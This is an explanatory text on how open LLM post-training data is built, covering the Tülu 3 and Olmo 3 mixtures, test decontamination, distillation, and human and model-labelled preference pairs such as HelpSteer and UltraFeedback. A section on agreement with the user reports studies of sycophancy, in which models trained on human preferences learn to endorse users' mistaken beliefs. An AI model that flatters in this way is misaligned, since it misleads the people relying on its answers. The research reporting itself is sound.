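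Most answers now come from stronger models, as they did for Alpaca. The Tülu 3 team generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace weak answers and supply missing ones. The reasoning in Olmo 3 Think's training data came mostly from two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Copying a stronger model's answers is cheap, but it seems to transfer the model's style more readily than its ability.

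Training on another model's answers also transfers unwanted traits. *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert's (2026) slides on building Olmo 3, mentions a model that introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The team filtered out answers that named other developers, were repetitive or were cut off. For Python problems, the team could use a better filter than appearance. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that passed a set of tests.

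Prompts from real users show what people ask for, but they are messy. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both draw on WildChat, a large collection of conversations between users and chatbots. WildChat contains so much role-play that one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts. The Olmo team capped each character at ten appearances.

Developers can also generate prompts for a particular skill. A model asked for thousands of coding problems tends to repeat itself, so Lambert and colleagues varied the request with about 250,000 short descriptions of people. A typical request asked for a coding problem and included a description such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". GPT-4o produced about 220,000 maths problems and 35,000 coding problems this way. It also wrote 29,980 prompts with checkable constraints, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs.

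### The Tülu 3 mixture

Lambert and colleagues first surveyed public datasets and reviewed each by hand. They looked for variety, for skills in which earlier open models were weak, and for clear licences. The licence check ruled out ShareGPT because the people who posted those conversations had never agreed to have them used in training. It also ruled out part of UltraFeedback, as well as HelpSteer2, whose prompts came partly from ShareGPT.

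To set the proportions, the team first trained specialised models, for example on maths data alone, to estimate how high each score could go. It then combined the best specialised sets and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets until the general model came closer to those limits. The final mixture has 939,344 prompts:

| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% |
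| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge, science and tables | 104,982 | 11% |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% |

Half of the Tülu 3 mixture is maths and code, whereas most of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The two projects had different users in mind, and harder skills may need more examples. Still, the Tülu 3 proportions come from a list of skills and the tests chosen to measure them, so a "better" model in this recipe is one that scores higher on those tests.

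The team then removed one part of the instruction data at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. Without WildChat, its AlpacaEval score fell from 12.4 to 7.5. Without the maths data, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the prompts built from descriptions of people, its IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Part of that last drop may have occurred because the model had less practice for the test itself, since the removed prompts used the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval.

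None of these removals moved the overall average by more than 2.1 points, so the average alone would not have shown most of what each dataset did. Ettinger and colleagues ran similar trials for Olmo 3 and found that datasets can also interfere with each other. Adding chat data to a small reasoning mixture raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5 but lowered the score on one coding test from 35.4 to 28.7.

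### Removing test questions from the training data

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the skill the test measures. Public datasets often contain test questions by accident, because their makers drew on the same websites as the test makers or reused one another's data.

The Tülu 3 team searched for sequences of eight tokens shared between test questions and training prompts. A token in a test question counted as matched if it lay inside an eight-token sequence that also appeared in a training prompt. If more than half of a question's tokens matched the same training prompt, the two counted as overlapping. For example, a 40-token question that shares 25 consecutive tokens with a training prompt has 62.5% of its tokens matched, so it overlaps. If the 25 shared tokens were scattered in runs of five, none would be matched.

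The team counted a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They discarded every dataset contaminated with a test reserved for the final evaluation. When a dataset was contaminated with a test used during development, they discarded it if the model did not need it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. Removing the matching prompts eliminated 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a maths dataset, and 5.4% of the WildChat conversations.

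This method catches maths problems that differ only in their numbers, but it misses reworded or translated questions. Lambert and colleagues also tried comparing meanings using numerical representations of the text, but this could not distinguish a reworded question from a different one on the same topic. During development, several rounds of removing matching data lowered the model's average score slightly. Leaked questions may have raised some of the earlier scores, but the removal also took away useful training data.

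Searching the post-training data can't show whether test questions were in the base model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning worked as well with meaningless rewards as with correct ones, apparently because the base model had been trained on the test questions. For RL-Zero, they therefore removed prompts that overlapped with Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, which is possible only when that data is available.

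### Settings for instruction tuning

The Tülu 3 team noticed that its training software produced worse models than another setup did with the same data. The cause was how the software averaged the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. In a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, averaging over all 1,010 tokens gives every token the same weight. But if the batch is too big for the GPU's memory, the software processes the answers separately, averages each one's loss, and averages the two results. A token in the short answer then counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one, so the finished model depends on how the software divides the batch.

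The team solved this by adding up the losses without dividing, so that every token counts equally and longer answers have more influence. A summed loss needs a different learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. In trials on a Llama 3.0 model with the older Tülu 2 data, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and two epochs, or passes through the data, worked best. Longer training brought no gain. The team used those settings for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both used 128 examples per update. The smaller model trained in six hours on 32 GPUs.

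Scores also depend on chance. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. The model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. This 2.6-point spread is larger than the effect of removing any one ingredient from the smaller model's training, although the smaller model varied by only 0.3 points across five seeds. The team kept the best run at each size, so the reported SFT scores partly reflect luck.

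### Whether 1,000 examples are enough

LIMA made the best-known case for small datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it style and format. In a separate trial with a smaller model, increasing the number of forum examples up to 16-fold did not improve answer quality, as rated by ChatGPT.

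The Tülu 3 results, however, suggest that more data helps and that instruction tuning teaches more than style. When Lambert and colleagues trained on larger samples of their mixture, the average score rose up to the full 939,344 prompts, with large gains on school maths, although the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. Removing the maths data lowered the model's score on GSM8K by 12 points.

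These experiments measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues asked people and ChatGPT which chat answers they preferred, while Lambert and colleagues mostly counted correct answers to maths, coding and knowledge questions. A thousand examples may be enough for a model to learn to sound like a good assistant but far too few for it to practise multi-step arithmetic. The Tülu 3 samples were also drawn proportionally from the mixture rather than chosen for quality, so they don't test LIMA's claim about careful selection. The Tülu 3 results do undermine the broader conclusion that more instruction data adds little, and open projects have since acted accordingly.

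More instruction data can also make a model worse. After Olmo 3 Think's SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues continued instruction tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, and the average score dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. The same answers were useful in DPO, where the team paired them with much worse ones and the average rose to 72.9. So by that point, training on the contrast between answers helped the model more than further imitation did.

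### Why the best SFT model may not lead to the best final model

Geng and Lambert warn against building a recipe one stage at a time, by finding the best SFT model, then applying the best DPO settings to it, and so on. While building Olmo 3, they saw one SFT model score below another but end up far ahead after both had gone through DPO. They report this in a single line on a slide, with no figures, so it is testimony from people who did the work more than a documented result.

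The evidence is firmer for the step after DPO. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team limited how much longer the chosen answers in its preference pairs could be than the rejected ones. The resulting DPO model wrote shorter answers and scored lower, especially in maths, but staff who tried it almost always preferred it. The team put both this model and the higher-scoring one through reinforcement learning, the last stage, and only then found that the concise model overtook the other. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, at 7 billion parameters, a concise model could make better use of the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning.

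Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, report a similar reversal in maths. With the same amount of SFT, models trained only on short examples could score higher than models trained on examples of mixed lengths before reinforcement learning, but often scored lower after it. Kang and colleagues also found that two passes through half of the examples usually beat one pass through all of them.

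The stages also partly overlap in what they improve. On ten tests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT. Adding only DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding only RLVR to 71.9, and adding both to 74.1. The combined gain of 4.0 points is less than the 4.4-point sum of the separate gains. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences are uncertain, but a team that has measured a stage alone can't assume it will get the same benefit when it runs the stages in sequence.

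A proper search would carry several candidates through every training stage, which multiplies the number of runs. Three SFT models with three DPO settings each would require nine reinforcement-learning runs, the most resource-intensive kind. The Olmo team lacked the resources to do this for its 32-billion-parameter Think model, so it reused the reinforcement-learning mixture from the 7-billion-parameter model.

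### What the leading open-weight models do in 2026

Lambert and Timbers write in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) that recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. DeepSeek R1 started the shift in January 2025 by making large-scale reinforcement learning the main source of improvement. Its developers used SFT mostly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning and to consolidate what it had learned.

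In 2026 several developers added multi-teacher distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer first trains a separate specialist for each area, such as maths, coding or web search, using SFT and reinforcement learning. The student then writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that area calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For each token, the training signal is

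log(probability under the teacher ÷ probability under the student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the signal is +0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the signal is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. RLVR gives one reward to a whole answer, even one thousands of tokens long, whereas the teacher scores every token. Because the student writes the answers, it also gets corrections for its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying the teacher's answers.

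According to Interconnects, Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra then scaled it to more than ten teachers each. Lambert gives three reasons why it spread. First, training one model on maths, code and other tasks together eventually improves it at some tasks but makes it worse at others. Second, specialist models are easier to train, and they let a large company divide the work among teams. Third, researchers had published more about how to train a student model on its own answers.

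The student usually doesn't match its teachers completely. Nvidia also found that teachers with very different training histories could not simply be merged. The histories differed because separate groups were developing the teachers and the student at the same time. This division of labour makes the method attractive but also causes some of its problems.

Not every leading developer has adopted distillation on the student's own answers. Moonshot AI doesn't mention it in its description of Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by combining three specialists through ordinary SFT on their answers, followed by more reinforcement learning. It isn't clear how much better distillation is than this simpler approach, but newer work still uses it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model distilled from seven specialists, with the reward from checkers switched off during distillation.

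DPO has largely disappeared from these recipes, but Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 at Ai2, says most developers now use preferences as a reward during reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly repairs flaws left by SFT on other models' answers, and that a developer with data from its own models has fewer to repair. Timbers thinks fashion may also play a part. He notes that Nvidia saw large gains from a traditional stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in Nemotron 3 Super, when few others still used one.

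### Why smaller projects keep the simpler sequence

Lambert attributes Ai2's three stages partly to the size of its staff. A few people can run SFT, DPO and RLVR one after another, while training a dozen specialist models takes a dozen data pipelines and people to coordinate them. A small project also tends to train its models on answers from Qwen or DeepSeek, and Lambert expects DPO to help in that case. He accepts that adding reasoning to the old recipe can't ultimately improve a model as much as rebuilding the recipe around reinforcement learning, but he isn't sure the newer approach would have been useful for models of Olmo's size.

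The gap may be narrowing. *Open-MOPD* (2026) offers an open recipe for merging only three specialist models, in maths, code and instruction following. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), an open recipe for models that handle images and text, describes distillation on the student's own answers as a standard stage for small models. A team that can use an existing model as the teacher avoids the expense of training specialists.

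Developers of new open models also still use DPO, though at different points in training. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, DPO comes before reinforcement learning.

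## Collecting preferences from people

DPO and reward models both learn from preference pairs, and the most direct way to get pairs is to pay people to compare answers. This requires finding prompts, generating answers, building a labelling interface, writing instructions for the labellers and continually checking their work. Companies rarely describe these steps publicly, so most of the detail comes from Nvidia's HelpSteer papers and from Lambert's account of buying such data.

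### Choosing prompts and answers

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia took more than 95% of the prompts for HelpSteer2 from ShareGPT. They used only the users' messages, because licences might restrict the use of the models' replies. The labellers were English speakers in the United States with no coding expertise, so the researchers removed prompts that were in other languages or contained code. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. They also had a language model rate every prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, then drew twice as many prompts from the top level as from any other.

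Because of these filters, HelpSteer2 contained almost no human judgements about code. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired specialists to fill that gap. They required a relevant degree for science and maths, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the 13 languages they added.

Developers next choose whose answers to compare. A developer trying to improve one model normally uses on-policy answers, meaning answers from that model, but a public dataset can't be on-policy for every model it is used to train. Nvidia aimed for variety instead. The two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt came from different sources, mostly three generations of Nvidia's own models, with 7.9% from the open-weight model Mixtral and 5.9% from human writers. HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models from several companies.

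Conversations are harder to label than single questions. Labellers usually judge only the last reply. If they judge replies at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the one they chose. Lambert raises the question, which he traces to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. Someone else might be less inclined to favour answers that agree with the prompt writer, but would have to be available after every turn.

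### Interfaces and scales

In Anthropic's early interface, a labeller talked to the model, picked the better of two replies and could add notes or rate the whole conversation. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers side by side during ordinary use. Ai2's public demo only asks for a thumbs up or down. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect judgements. For example, he notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

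Labellers can rate each answer by itself, for example 4 out of 5, or rank answers in order. Most developers train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information.

Labellers who compare two answers usually also rate how much better one is than the other. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave labellers six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Labellers could also mark both answers as invalid. The team left out the tie to stop labellers from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

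Forcing a choice also produces labels that are close to random. Nvidia could catch many of these because three to five people judged each pair. It kept the three judgements closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. If two people slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the average of −1, −1 and 1 is −0.33, which rounds to 0. The result was 0 for 22% of the samples, and the team left these out of training. With one labeller per pair and no tie option, each of those samples would have entered the data as a real preference.

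### What one bit leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the winner of each comparison, so it treats "slightly better" and "much better" the same. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2-Preference data to test whether the lost information matters.

One reward model used the ordinary training formula, and another multiplied the penalty for each pair by the strength of the preference. For example, if the labellers called the chosen answer much better, a penalty of 0.37 became 3 × 0.37 = 1.11, giving the pair three times the influence. The ordinary version scored 91.5% on RewardBench and the weighted version 92.7%. A third version subtracted the strength from the gap between the two answers' scores, which required a bigger gap for a stronger preference. It scored 91.5%, the same as the ordinary version.

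The same labellers had also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, which allowed a direct comparison of ratings and preferences. The difference between two answers' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when both answers had the same rating, the labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A five-step rating therefore misses many of the distinctions people make between close answers. (The labellers chose between the answers right after rating them, so a wish to be consistent may have raised the correlation.)

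A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, slightly above all three models trained on comparisons alone. Training that model further on the weighted comparisons raised the score to 93.7%. These differences are small and the test was already close to its ceiling, so they don't establish that one format is better. They do suggest collecting both when the budget allows, since labellers have already read the answers to provide either one.

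Written reasons were less useful in this test. The labellers had explained each choice, and the team trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the winner. This model scored 88.1%, while a version that only named the winner scored 90.0%.

### Instructions, calibration and a six-week contract

Lambert gives a contract of about $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a small purchase. The buyer first has to find a vendor with labellers available. Vendors favour large budgets and famous customers, and they often discount the first batches to attract new customers. For maths and coding, the buyer has to reserve labellers weeks ahead.

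The buyer and the vendor then agree on instructions that define a good answer, set priorities and cover edge cases. The HelpSteer3-Preference guide encouraged labellers to check facts online but banned them from using language models. Labellers had to penalise answers in the wrong language, consider whether comments made code readable, and justify each choice in 10 to 50 words.

Data arrives in weekly batches, and the first weeks are for calibration. Labellers find cases that the instructions didn't anticipate. In HelpSteer2, for example, they needed to know whether "coherence" covered earlier turns of a conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the request itself was unclear. Clarifying these points helped raise agreement on helpfulness. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428 even after filtering, perhaps because nearly every answer was coherent, which left labellers few differences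 to judge.

Lambert expects buyers to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. If the six batches are equal in size and the buyer discards the first two, the cost of each usable week of data rises from about $83,000 to $125,000.

By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. The buyer has to train on each batch as it arrives to check this, which requires working training code and tests from the start. A team without them can't give the vendor useful corrections, and may end up collecting comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in during the last weeks. Postponing the work is hard because vendors schedule their staff weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model.

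### The open human datasets

Anthropic released HH-RLHF, the data from its early work on helpfulness and harmlessness, in April 2022. OpenAssistant followed a year later with comparisons by volunteers in several languages. Both datasets allow commercial use, but HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) considers their quality low by current standards because of weak models, simple prompts and few checks on the labellers.

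For HelpSteer2, Nvidia trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, and tested them on the part of RewardBench that requires telling a good answer from a very good one. Guessing scores 50% on this part. The model trained on HH-RLHF scored 54.6%, the OpenAssistant one 59.2%, and the original HelpSteer one 59.7%. The HelpSteer2 model scored 80.3%, although HH-RLHF has roughly ten times as many pairs. Better labelling probably contributed, but HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer models, and the test doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

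| Dataset | Size | Labellers | Agreement after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | 37,120 rated answers | About 200, one per answer | Not applicable |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 pairs of rated answers | About 1,000, at least three per answer | 0.791 for helpfulness |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs | Three to five per pair | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 from 77 countries and regions, three to five per pair | 0.890 |

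Nvidia calculated the agreement figures from the labels it kept. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement was only 0.489 before Nvidia set aside outlying judgements, removed pairs with wide disagreement and dropped near-ties. For HelpSteer3-Preference, it used similar filters but kept the near-ties so users can decide what to do with them.

People also used the scale differently across the parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. Labels for the general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" on either side, while those for the multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. Scale AI labelled the first three parts and Translated labelled the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, may have been easier. Neither explanation fits all the data, because the code prompts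 also came from ShareGPT but have strong labels, and Scale AI's labels for HelpSteer2-Preference cluster around a tie. The difference matters to anyone who weights pairs by strength, because "much better" may not mean the same thing in each part.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) later reported in *The Model Organism Lottery* that, after mixing HelpSteer3 data into their training sets, they discovered that about 36% of it was duplicated, compared with at most 0.5% of HH-RLHF. The HelpSteer3 data they used may not match the 40,476 preference pairs exactly, but if the same share of those pairs were duplicates, only about 26,000 would be distinct. Duplicates give some judgements extra weight and can inflate a validation score if copies of the same pair end up in both the training and validation data.

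### Confident answers and hidden errors

Careful filtering can't remove a mistake that most labellers make. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone leads to such mistakes.

In one study, one group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten types of error while another group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by any criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstating information from the request lowered it much less. A single preference can therefore hide an error that a user would care about.

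In the next experiment, the researchers gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, but these opposite results are hard to explain by carelessness alone.

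In a preference dataset, this bias would appear as chosen answers that sound more certain than the rejected ones without being more accurate. In the experiment, assertiveness correlated with overall ratings at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident.

Asking about correctness separately, as HelpSteer does, is only a partial remedy, because a poor impression of an answer can still affect its other scores. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed labellers an answer to a different prompt. The labellers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had instructions to judge facts independently of the request.

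Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and motivated labellers, or several labellers with a careful way of combining their judgements. Adding labellers reduces random mistakes but does not remove a bias they share. Fact-checking, which Nvidia encouraged for HelpSteer3-Preference, addresses the problem more directly, though it slows each comparison.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing their mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origins in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the human choice:

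P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors that an answer would be preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature had a large effect, and the strongest changed the chance of being preferred by about six percentage points.

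How these labels affect a model's behaviour is less certain. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. But the same reward model selected more truthful answers when prompted to prefer them, which suggests that without the prompt it sometimes favoured sycophancy over truth.

However, agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers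 from five countries.

The gap varied with the type of claim and the dataset. In HH-RLHF, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. These results weaken the idea that human labels in general teach models to flatter, but the Chatbot Arena figure shows that some human data rewards agreement where a correction would be better. Rewarding agreement carries some risk even when the agreement is appropriate, because a model may learn only that agreement earns a reward.

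Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the labellers' roles. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF judged answers as if they had written the requests, Chatbot Arena voters judged answers to their own requests, and Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values. The prompts and answers also differed, so nobody can yet say how much the role matters. The researchers recommend using a more representative group of labellers, then checking how the data treats valid and invalid claims and rebalancing it before training.

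### Length, polish and position

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), crowdworkers compared GPT-4's answers with ones written by people and often preferred GPT-4's, commonly citing their length, elegant style and extra information. Those who chose the human answer tended to mention that it was brief. Extra information can be an advantage, so a preference for longer answers is a bias only when the added text doesn't help.

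Researchers can look for this bias by measuring how strongly answer length correlates with helpfulness ratings. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the newer labellers less. But the average answer also grew from about 500 to 1,500 characters, and longer answers in the first dataset may have been better because the short ones were incomplete.

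Separate ratings for verbosity help a reward model distinguish length from quality. Developers can also ask labellers to penalise padding, and they can correct for length during training.

The order of the answers can also matter. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have been more impressed by the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order would rule out the latter explanation and stop a preference for one position from favouring a particular model.

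### Why so little of this data is public

According to Lambert, vendors' standard contracts often prohibit companies that buy preference data from releasing it. A company that has spent millions on comparisons also has little reason to give them to competitors. Publishing the models' answers can require permission too, and Nvidia needed an agreement with Mistral to include answers from two Mistral models in HelpSteer3-Preference. On-policy data is also less useful to others because it targets the mistakes of one family of models.

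Labelling instructions usually stay private too. According to *Lecture 8*, OpenAI published its guide for InstructGPT but later took it down, and Lambert recovered the copy on his website.

Without the instructions and the individual labels, outsiders can't tell whether labellers followed the guide, how often they disagreed or whose judgements the developer discarded. They also can't repeat the analyses of sycophancy on the data behind the leading models, so they don't know whether the labellers rewarded agreement, as Chatbot Arena voters did, or discouraged it, as Community Alignment's labellers did. Even basic faults such as duplicates are hard to find without access to the data. Szablewski and colleagues could count the repeated samples in HelpSteer3 because Nvidia had let anyone download it.

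## Making preference pairs with models and rules

Human comparisons are expensive and mostly private, so open projects make most of their preference pairs with other models. In Lambert's example, a small contract for human labels costs about $500,000. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers to about 271,000 prompts for roughly $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Some projects avoid even that cost by checking answers with a program or by assuming that the larger of two models wrote the better answer.

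### The UltraFeedback pipeline

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 adapted the procedure that Cui and colleagues designed for UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca and included several sizes of the same family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If answers from one family always won, a model trained on the pairs might learn that family's style instead of what made the answers good. With several sizes in the pool, answers in the same style win some comparisons and lose others.

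GPT-4 then rated the answers. To keep its ratings consistent, Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of each score, showed it all four answers together and required a reason for every rating.

Lambert and colleagues updated the procedure for Tülu 3:

1. Select prompts. The team reused prompts from instruction tuning and added unused ones from the same sources. It also took UltraFeedback's prompts, leaving out those from TruthfulQA because that was one of its tests, and attached new constraints to some older prompts.
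2. Generate answers. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of newer ones, answered each prompt. For some prompts, one answer came from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself, which made the data partly on-policy.
3. Rate the answers. GPT-4o scored each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. Form a pair. The team averaged the four ratings and marked the answer with the highest average as chosen. It drew the rejected answer at random from those with lower averages.

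GPT-4o also belonged to the pool, so it sometimes rated its own answers.

### What the average hides

Suppose the prompt is "In three sentences, explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and the judge gives four answers these (invented) ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lively, but claims that the sky reflects the sea | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
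| B: accurate but dry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C: mostly accurate, four sentences long | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| D: vague and too technical | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.50 |

A and B both average 4.25, although only A contains a mistake. They can't form a pair, because the rejected answer must have a lower average than the chosen one. The data therefore lacks the most informative comparison, between a lively explanation with a mistake and a dry but correct one.

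The software still has to pick one of the two as the chosen answer. If it picks A and then draws C as the rejected answer, the chosen answer is the less truthful one. A developer could discard pairs in which the chosen answer has the lower truthfulness rating, but this would leave fewer pairs.

### Which parts of the pipeline mattered

To test the parts of this pipeline, Lambert and colleagues trained models on different versions of the data and compared their benchmark scores.

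Performance improved with more prompts but not with more pairs from the same prompts. Pairing UltraFeedback's four answers per prompt in more ways expanded it from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 without adding prompts. The largest version did about as well on average as the smallest, but slightly worse on school maths, chat and reading comprehension. Prompts that the model had not seen during instruction tuning worked slightly better than reused ones, though the best mixture contained both.

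The team also compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one answer always came from the SFT model. Including the SFT model's answers raised the average score, but the set labelled on-policy makes up only 7% of the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The choice of judge made little difference. Five models rated the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team trained a model on each set of labels:

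| Judge | Average benchmark score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

Changing only the random seed had moved the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's average by 0.3 points, so most of these judges are too close to rank. The team chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and fast. An open-weight judge, Llama 3.1 405B, did practically as well, which helps projects that want to avoid depending on OpenAI. But the similar scores don't show that the labels were right, because all five judges may make the same mistakes, such as favouring long answers.

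In another trial, the team kept the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a third dataset, MultiPref, and replaced their answers and labels with new ones from the pipeline. The new versions produced better models. For HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's labels replaced human ones, but the answers changed too, and many of the new ones came from stronger models, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than people.

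The final mixtures differ by model size:

| Source of the pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuning prompts, on-policy | 19,444 | 19,444 |
| Instruction-tuning prompts, other models' answers | 96,911 | 96,911 |
| Ordinary prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | 65,530 |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 10,792 |
| WildChat prompts reused from instruction tuning | 17,207 | 17,207 |
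| New WildChat prompts | – | 82,783 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, cleaned | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| Constraint prompts built from descriptions of people | 19,890 | – |
| Total | 271,409 | 334,302 |

These mixtures raised the average by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one, compared with training on UltraFeedback alone. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less to gain from UltraFeedback because weaker models had written most of the answers in that dataset.

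### Pairs made by rule

If a program can check an answer, the developer doesn't need a judge to label it. For a maths problem with a known solution, a model can write eight answers, and the developer can pair the correct ones with the incorrect ones. Two correct and six incorrect answers give 12 possible pairs. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the problem gives no pairs.

These labels are reliable only about the final result. A chosen answer may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, while a rejected one may contain a good explanation and an error in the last line. The two answers may also differ in ways unrelated to correctness. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports pairs in Code-Preference-Pairs, a public coding dataset, in which both programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had more comments.

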